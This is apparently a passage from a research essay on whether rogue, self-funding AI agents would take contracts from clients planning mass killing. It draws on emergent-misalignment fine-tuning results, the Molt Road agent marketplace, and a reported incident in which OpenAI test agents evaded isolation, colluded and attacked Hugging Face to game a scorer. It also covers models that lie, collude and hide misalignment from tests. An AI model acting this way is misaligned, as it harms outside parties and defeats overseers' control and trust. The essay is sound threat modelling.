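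Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model has already learned something like a wrongdoer's character from human writing, and narrow training strengthens it. Another is that the model infers a general intention from its training data, as the classroom example suggests. A third is that the cause lies in the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that the experiments behind these theories used different models, data and methods, so they can't settle the question.

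### Whether a fraud agent would also help with killing

Someone could fine-tune a model to run scams, release it as a self-funding agent and lose control of it. If the scam training also made the model broadly malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment, it might help a mass-casualty client even though nobody trained it to do so. It could still refuse to help with killing if the training only made it willing to defraud people.

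Domingues and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this because they measured different kinds of misconduct separately. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 sets of data that earlier research had linked to emergent misalignment. They then asked each model questions outside the subject of its training, from a collection of 3,202 items. For each kind of misconduct they compared the rate before training, r, with the rate afterwards, r′, and calculated

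shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. The table gives average shifts for deception, for dangerous content in general, and for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm:

| Model | Deception | Dangerous content | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.080 |
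| Qwen3-8B | 0.408 | 0.172 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.334 | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Training can apparently make a model more deceptive while leaving most of its reluctance to help with weapons of mass destruction intact. Gemma-4-31B is the most hopeful case. It became considerably more deceptive, but training had no measurable effect on its answers about CBRN harm. For most of the other models, the CBRN shift was less than, or only slightly more than, a tenth as large as the shift in deception.

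The formula makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is because it divides each increase by the largest increase possible, and the models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases before the extra training. For a model that starts at 60%, a shift of 0.425 is a rise of 17 percentage points, to 77%. If Ministral gave harmful answers to 10% of CBRN questions at first, its shift of 0.176 would be a rise of about 16 points, to about 26%. A client who can ask more than once may need only one harmful answer.

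Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its change may be confusion rather than bad intent. The near-zero results for Qwen3.8-27B may have a technical explanation. The researchers trained small add-ons instead of the whole model, and the add-ons left much of the model untouched because of its unusual design. Automated judges scored all the answers, and the researchers trained each combination of model and data only once.

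None of the 13 datasets consisted of fraud. The closest was probably the one containing incorrect financial advice, which produced an average shift across all kinds of misconduct less than half that of the datasets that taught flattery or made-up facts. This is mildly reassuring, but incorrect financial advice isn't theft, and an agent that defrauds people every day would get a much clearer lesson about harming others for gain.

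The simulated businesses also suggest that dispositions can be quite specific, since Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused insurance fraud. Human sellers often draw similar lines. The darknet market Agora, for example, sold guns but banned poisons. If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model learned from human writing, training on fraud might bring out a con artist, and most con artists in fiction and court records don't help with massacres. However, training on insecure code produced a model that argued for human eradication, which isn't typical of careless or dishonest programmers either. The character it brought out seems to have been much less specific than the training data.

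Domingues and colleagues cite earlier research in which even harmless fine-tuning made models less likely to decline harmful requests. Unlike emergent misalignment, this doesn't require the model to acquire bad intentions. An agent that retrained itself only on translation jobs might therefore become more compliant and accept a dangerous contract. In Domingues and colleagues' own experiments, though, overall refusal rates changed little. They fell by about six percentage points at most and rose in three of the eight models.

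A model trained lightly on fraud seems more likely than not to still refuse most open requests for help with mass killing. This is less likely for an agent that keeps training on its own crimes for months, because the experiments used only one round of training. Testing such an agent beforehand may not show whether it would refuse, since some attempts to fix emergent misalignment only hide it. The model then passes standard tests but still misbehaves when something in a later conversation triggers it.

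An agent that is instructed to commit fraud but not retrained is a different case. Emergent misalignment, as Betley and colleagues studied it, requires a change to the model's parameters. Instructions and notes can still push the agent towards bad behavior, but deleting them would restore the original model. An agent that commits fraud but refuses murder would therefore probably be easier to find among instructed agents than among retrained ones.

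### Molt Road

A website that opened at the end of January 2026 briefly looked like a criminal market run by AI agents. Its creator built it in less than a week and introduced it as "Silk Road but for agents", according to *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* (Cardiet, 2026). Agents could register, trade and build a reputation while humans watched. The first version had categories for weapons, contraband and forged documents, and its listings included leaked data and identity-laundering services.

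Molt Road officially described its listings as roleplay and its credits as fake. Within days the creator had replaced the illicit categories with bland ones such as consulting and content, and was discussing real payments. On 8 February somebody reported a flaw that let tokens leave the site's treasury while its records showed the withdrawal had failed. The next day the site came back as a game in which agents collect items and climb through criminal ranks without real money.

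Cardiet, who works for the security company Vectra AI, treats the site as a prototype for automated crime. The site shows how quickly one person can build a marketplace with escrow for agents. But it isn't evidence that agents would sell weapons, because an agent that lists an imaginary rifle for imaginary credits hasn't agreed to supply anyone. The idea of trading came from the site, which gave agents daily quests that rewarded sales and encouraged them to try riskier categories. Some owners may also have told their agents to join for fun.

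Molt Road is mainly useful as an example of how a fictional setting can make an illegal trade seem acceptable to a model. A mass-casualty client could also disguise the purpose of a real job by presenting it as part of a game.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments offered a self-funding agent a contract from a client who admitted to planning mass killing. In the business tests, the agents had a profit motive but no such client. In the tests of harmful tasks, the agents received malicious requests but had no business to protect and were usually offered no fee. Domingues and colleagues asked models questions but didn't give them jobs to carry out.

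A test that combined these elements wouldn't need dangerous technical content, because the testers would only record whether the agent accepted the contract. They could let an agent run a simulated business for several months and then have a client approach it, with a different fee in each run. If the agent's refusals persist, it should turn down $5 million as readily as $500. An agent that follows the acceptance rule should switch from refusing to accepting at some fee, and that fee should be lower if the agent expects an early shutdown. If refusals erode, agents that have spent months cheating customers should accept more often than agents with an honest history.

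A refusal would be harder to interpret. The agent might object to murder, suspect a sting, or realise that it was in a test. The testers could vary the agent's perceived risk of getting caught and see whether it still refused when it believed it wouldn't be. They could do less about an agent that recognised the test. Fable 5 sometimes excused its misconduct on the grounds that its customers weren't real, and another model could refuse to help with a massacre because it assumed that somebody was watching.

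## From one agent's choice to a whole population's

Suppose a model in this experiment refused 9,999 of every 10,000 offers from mass-casualty clients. One could fairly say that agents built on this model almost never accept, but a client who can reach enough of them may still find one that does.

### How rare acceptances add up

If n agents decide independently and each accepts with probability p, the chance that at least one accepts is

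1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01%, the chance that at least one agent accepts is about 10% for 1,000 agents and about 63% for 10,000. To keep that chance below 1% for 10,000 agents, p would have to be no higher than about one in a million. Testers could hardly confirm a rate that low, because they would need some three million refusals in a row. If they see no acceptances in N independent trials, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N.

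Strictly, n is the number of agents that receive an offer, and each offer carries a risk for the client. Suppose 1% of agents would report the client to the police, and the first report ends the search. A client who approaches agents one at a time then has only about a 1% chance of finding a willing agent before another one reports the client, however large the population is. A large population is therefore most dangerous if the agents that refuse don't report the client. A client could instead send all the offers at once from an untraceable account, though the police might then learn that somebody was planning an attack.

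Agents copied within one lineage share a model and similar instructions, so they will probably make the same choice. If they always did, the chance that at least one agent is willing to take such a contract would depend on the number of lineages and not on the number of copies in each. Ten lineages that each have a 5% chance of being willing give about a 40% chance that at least one is, whether each has ten copies or ten thousand. But a willing lineage with ten thousand copies is worse than one with ten, because deleting the copy that took the job leaves 9,999 others that would take the next one.

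Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between. They keep different notes and serve different customers, and a language model's output is partly random. The last row of the table assumes that each copy also has its own 0.01% chance of accepting, even if the rest of its lineage refuses.

| Population | Chance that at least one agent accepts |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent agents at 0.01% each | about 10% |
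| 10,000 independent agents at 0.01% each | about 63% |
| 10 lineages at 5% each, with identical copies | about 40% |
| 10 lineages at 5% each, with 1,000 copies that also vary individually | about 78% |

### Who stayed out of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some of the best evidence on how much similar agents vary. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure its models' hacking skills. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of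 the attackers ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 hoped to learn something about the scorer. Since profit was not the motive, the attack can't show whether agents would help with killing for a fee, but it shows how differently agents with the same training behaved when faced with the same temptation.

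Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly. Only 58% of all the agents on the board joined, but that figure may overstate how much the agents differed, because some of the others may have stopped running before the attack or arrived after it.

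One agent refused outright because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided on ethical grounds not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. Many knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

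There may have been more refusals. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably. Still, at most about 50 of the 533 stayed out for any reason.

OpenAI's technical report suggests that agents often stayed out of the attack because of their circumstances. They were more likely to use the message board and join the attack if their tasks were harder or if they could reason for longer. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an easier task had less reason to look for help, so its absence is only weak evidence of scruples. A self-funding agent may face similar pressure when it can't pay a bill. A copy that is short of money might look for a dangerous contract, while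 another with the same dispositions but more money might never consider one.

Instructions seem to matter too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside its task. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than the models in its experiments, but even a much smaller effect would be important. If careless instructions raised p from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of at least one acceptance among 1,000 agents would rise from about 10% to almost 100%.

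The agents also influenced each other. The share taking part jumped from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent showed that an attack could work. If rogue agents shared news in this way, the first to accept a contract could make others more likely to accept, and a client might end up with many sellers instead of one.

A population of unrelated rogue agents would probably vary more than this one. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which presumably encouraged the agents to join in. The agents were also trying to pass a test. Training against helping with mass murder may also hold up much better than training against hacking. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful.

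### Costs that fall on other agents

OpenAI responded to the attack by shutting down the research model's whole family. By 23 July it had reported stopping all work that used these models, and it locked away their weights. The shutdown affected every copy, including those that had never seen the message board. A rogue agent that helped with a massacre could provoke a similar response against other rogue agents, while it alone kept the fee.

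Suppose there are 1,000 agents like the safest one in the earlier example, each with a 1% monthly risk of shutdown and a continuation value of $20 million. If an attack leads governments to pursue all rogue agents harder, and the monthly risk rises to 1.5%, each agent's continuation value falls to $13.3 million. An agent that considers only the chance that investigators trace the job to it will accept any fee above $3.2 million. One that also considers the crackdown's effect on its own business will require about $8.9 million.

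At a fee of $10 million, the agent accepts the contract and comes out about $1.1 million ahead, while the other 999 agents lose about $6.7 billion between them. No terrorist group could pay enough to cover that loss, but it doesn't have to, because only one agent needs to agree. Economists call this kind of loss an externality because whoever makes the decision bears only a small part of the damage, as when a factory pollutes a river.

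An agent is more likely to accept if it expects others to. At a fee of $5 million, an agent that believes it is the only possible seller refuses, because it would lose more from the crackdown than it would gain. But if another agent will take the job anyway, the crackdown will come regardless, and refusing only gives up the fee. With these figures, the agent accepts once it puts the chance of another accepting above about 58%. A lack of trust might therefore lead agents to compete for a job they would otherwise all refuse.

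This assumes that the attack needs only one AI seller and that governments blame rogue agents in general. If investigators never learned that an AI had helped, governments would not crack down. Or they might pursue only the lineage responsible, and the other agents would then lose little.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines a similar problem among people with good intentions. Any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them care only about the common good, but they may misjudge whether the step is wise. If each acts on personal judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group, because one overly optimistic member is enough.

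For example, suppose that a project would do moderate harm, and that each of the group's five members independently has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58%. The proposed remedy is for members to give some weight to what the others think, even when they feel sure of their own judgment.

The curse applies to rogue agents insofar as they make mistakes. If thousands of agents estimate their chance of exposure and some get it badly wrong, the ones that accept will mostly be those that underestimated it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect at auctions, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible agent would therefore ask how many others had already refused the client, but it would have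 no reliable way to find out.

The analogy fails because the agents' motives differ. In the philosophers' example, the members want the same thing and disagree only because some of them are wrong, so sharing what they know should bring them closer to agreement. A profit-seeking agent could understand exactly how much harm a contract would do to the other agents and still accept, because it gets the fee and they don't. Better information would stop the agents that had underestimated their own risk, but it wouldn't stop this one. Better information might even persuade an overly cautious agent to accept.

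*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect every group of agents. An agent that knows it is fallible, and knows that others have the same option, can compensate by acting less often. This seems right for agents with a shared aim, but among competing agents such caution removes only the part of the problem that comes from mistakes.

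### Whether copies would count the full cost

Copies might avoid the problem if each treated the lineage's losses as its own. If all 1,000 agents in the example belonged to one lineage and cared about its total profit, the lowest acceptable fee would rise from $8.9 million to about $6.7 billion. Even for a lineage of ten, it would be about $69 million, more than twice al-Qaeda's annual spending before the September 11 attacks.

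Copies of the same model don't automatically have a common interest. Two copies that are each instructed to fill their own wallet are competitors. The simplest way to make them consider everyone's losses from the crackdown is to give them a shared wallet, one of the arrangements that Qu and colleagues describe. A copy trying to grow the shared balance has to consider how the crackdown would affect every contributor.

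Copies with private wallets might still cooperate because they reason alike. Suppose a client makes them all the same offer at once. A copy could think that its choice has no influence on the others, and accept. Or it could think that the others are reasoning the same way and will reach the same answer, so either they all accept or they all refuse. Philosophers disagree about which view is rational. The second view also works less well if the client approaches only one copy, because the others then have no decision to make. That copy would have to ask what rule it would want every copy to follow, and current models may not reason this way unless prompted.

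The agents in the Hugging Face attack showed some loyalty to their peers. Those with identical tasks formed teams, and some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to learn something useful for the rest. One volunteer wanted to delay, but after another agent pressured it, it apparently decided that the benefit to the others outweighed its own loss. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

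This gives some support to the idea that copies would count each other's losses. But in July loyalty led agents to join an attack, because they thought it would help the group. A lineage that needed money might accept a terrorist's fee for the same reason, especially if its members underestimated the crackdown. And if ten lineages each cared only about their own copies, each would still ignore the losses it caused the other nine.

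### The Sinaloa cartel's fentanyl ban

Human criminals who suffer the consequences of each other's crimes have sometimes tried to enforce restraint. Darknet markets could ban a product by expelling its vendors. The Chapitos, a Sinaloa Cartel faction in Mexico led by sons of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, announced a ban on a much more valuable trade and apparently enforced it by killing people.

In June 2023 the Mexican weekly Ríodoce reported that the Chapitos had ordered fentanyl producers in Sinaloa to stop. Soon afterwards, authorities began finding bodies on the outskirts of Culiacán, the state capital, according to InSight Crime's *An extradition and a fentanyl prohibition as Mexico tries a counterdrug reset*. Some victims were handcuffed and had hundreds of fentanyl pills beside them. Suppliers said networks linked to Ismael Zambada, another Sinaloa Cartel leader, were also enforcing the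 order. One independent supplier said everything was "at a standstill".

The public announcement came that October, on banners that forbade anyone in Sinaloa to make, sell or transport fentanyl or to sell the chemicals for it. Mexican authorities didn't confirm that the banners were genuine, but sources in the region told ABC News that they were. Mexico News Daily's *Cartels scale up anti-fentanyl campaign* reports that similar banners then appeared in Sonora, signed by allies of the Chapitos, and in Tijuana, signed by the Tijuana Cartel.

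Mike Vigil, a former head of international operations at the DEA, called the ban "pure propaganda". He said in Newsday's *Banners purportedly from Mexico's Sinaloa cartel say gang has sworn off sales* that there was no sign of the cartel moving away from fentanyl. He thought the Chapitos wanted to relieve the pressure on them after the United States raised the rewards for their capture. Mexico had also extradited one of the brothers, Ovidio Guzmán López, that September. The banners did contain propaganda, since they claimed that the Chapitos had never dealt in fentanyl.

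However, a mid-level cartel member told the Wall Street Journal that he was destroying the 25 laboratories he oversaw and that the group was killing people who kept producing, according to The Week's *Mexico's Sinaloa cartel bans fentanyl, reportedly under pain of death*. He had a reason to make the ban sound real, but the evidence from suppliers and the bodies in Culiacán supports his account. The ban could easily have been both a publicity campaign and a real order, because American pressure would hardly have eased if fentanyl from Sinaloa had kept arriving as before. The killings would also look much the same if the Chapitos were getting rid of independent competitors while protecting their own production.

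Even if the order was real, it didn't stop all production. Latin Times, citing InSight Crime, reports that other groups moved production further north to get away from the Chapitos. The fall in American fentanyl seizures and overdose deaths doesn't settle whether the order was real. The University of Virginia's *Cartel Decapitation Disrupts Fentanyl Supply Chains* credits enforcement against the cartel for the decline that began in 2023, but a real ban could also have contributed. The paper takes later spikes in seizures as a sign that rival factions were rebuilding the trade.

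The alliance behind the ban didn't last. US authorities arrested Zambada in July 2024 together with another of El Chapo's sons, whom Zambada accused of tricking him. According to InSight Crime, this led to a war between the Chapitos and Zambada's faction. A faction at war needs money urgently and may have less of a future to protect, so it has less reason to give up a profitable drug.

### Whether rogue agents could police one another

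The Chapitos had advantages that rogue agents would mostly lack. They controlled territory, had gunmen, and could find a laboratory by asking around. They were also a large enough part of the trade to benefit from protecting it. A contract between a client and an anonymous agent is much harder for others to notice than a laboratory, and an agent with a bad reputation could start again under a new name.

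Agents could still refuse to trade with a suspected offender, warn marketplaces about it or report it to the police. They could even pose as clients to find out which agents would accept. An agent's reason to do any of this depends on how much future income it stands to lose. In the earlier example, a crackdown that raises the monthly risk of shutdown by half a percentage point costs each agent about $6.7 million, so preventing one could be worth a lot of effort even for an agent acting alone. For an agent that already has a 10% monthly risk of shutdown, the same increase costs only about $95,000. Agents that governments already pursue hard therefore have little reason to police other agents.

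An agent with more at stake may still wait for others to act, since it would benefit from their work without taking any risk. A large lineage is less likely to wait because it would bear more of the damage itself. But it might act like the Chapitos, punishing others for taking these contracts because it has so much at stake, while exempting itself because it has the power to.

In less than a week, the July agents created rules for claiming ownership of a task and for telling others to hold or stop. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. These rules often worked, but agents also ignored them. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

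But the agents put most of this effort into keeping a joint project running smoothly and made little attempt to protect outsiders. The best example of ethical restraint, the veto on the e-mail, came from an agent that probably took part in the attack. When agents saw something alarming, they sometimes raised it on the message board and treated the other agents as the proper authority. Rogue agents might similarly stop a contract that threatened them all and approve one they thought nobody would trace.

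### Whether selection favours scruples or caution

A population of agents that copy themselves could also change even if no individual agent does. If copies inherit whatever made the original successful, the types that earn more and last longer will become more common. This could favour unscrupulous agents, which have more ways to earn money, or cautious ones, which give the police less reason to look for them.

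Enforcement could decide which effect is stronger. Suppose half of the agents do only honest work, and each month their number grows by 6% through copying and shrinks by 4% through shutdowns. The other half also run scams, which bring in more money, so they grow by 9% a month but lose 8% to shutdowns. The honest agents then have net growth of 2% a month and the scammers 1%, and after five years honest agents make up about 64% of the population. If governments instead shut down 8% of both types each month, the honest agents shrink by 2% a month and make up only about 14% after five years. Shutting down scammers at a higher rate is a form of conditional repression, which Lessing studied among drug cartels, and it could make the population more honest even if no agent understood the policy.

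Selection of this kind acts on everyday business, so it would have little direct effect on how agents respond to offers from mass-casualty clients, which most agents would never receive. An agent's willingness to help with killing would probably change as a side effect of something else. The experiments on narrow training suggest that scamming could erode its other scruples, while caution might make it avoid any client the police care about. But a cautious agent isn't necessarily scrupulous, and selection might instead produce agents that are better at hiding, which would have less to fear from a dangerous contract.

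People will also interfere with selection by continuing to launch new agents and choosing their goals. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that in dozens of recent breaches, humans set the objective and the agents improvised the means. Some new agents will be reckless even in a population where recklessness is a disadvantage, and they may last long enough to meet a client.

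A single large fee could also give a sudden advantage to a lineage that accepts these contracts. At the running cost of $168 a week from the earlier example, the $1.8 million profit from one contract would keep more than 200 agents going for a year. If the lineage avoided the search that followed the attack, it would have both the money and its own notes showing that such work pays.
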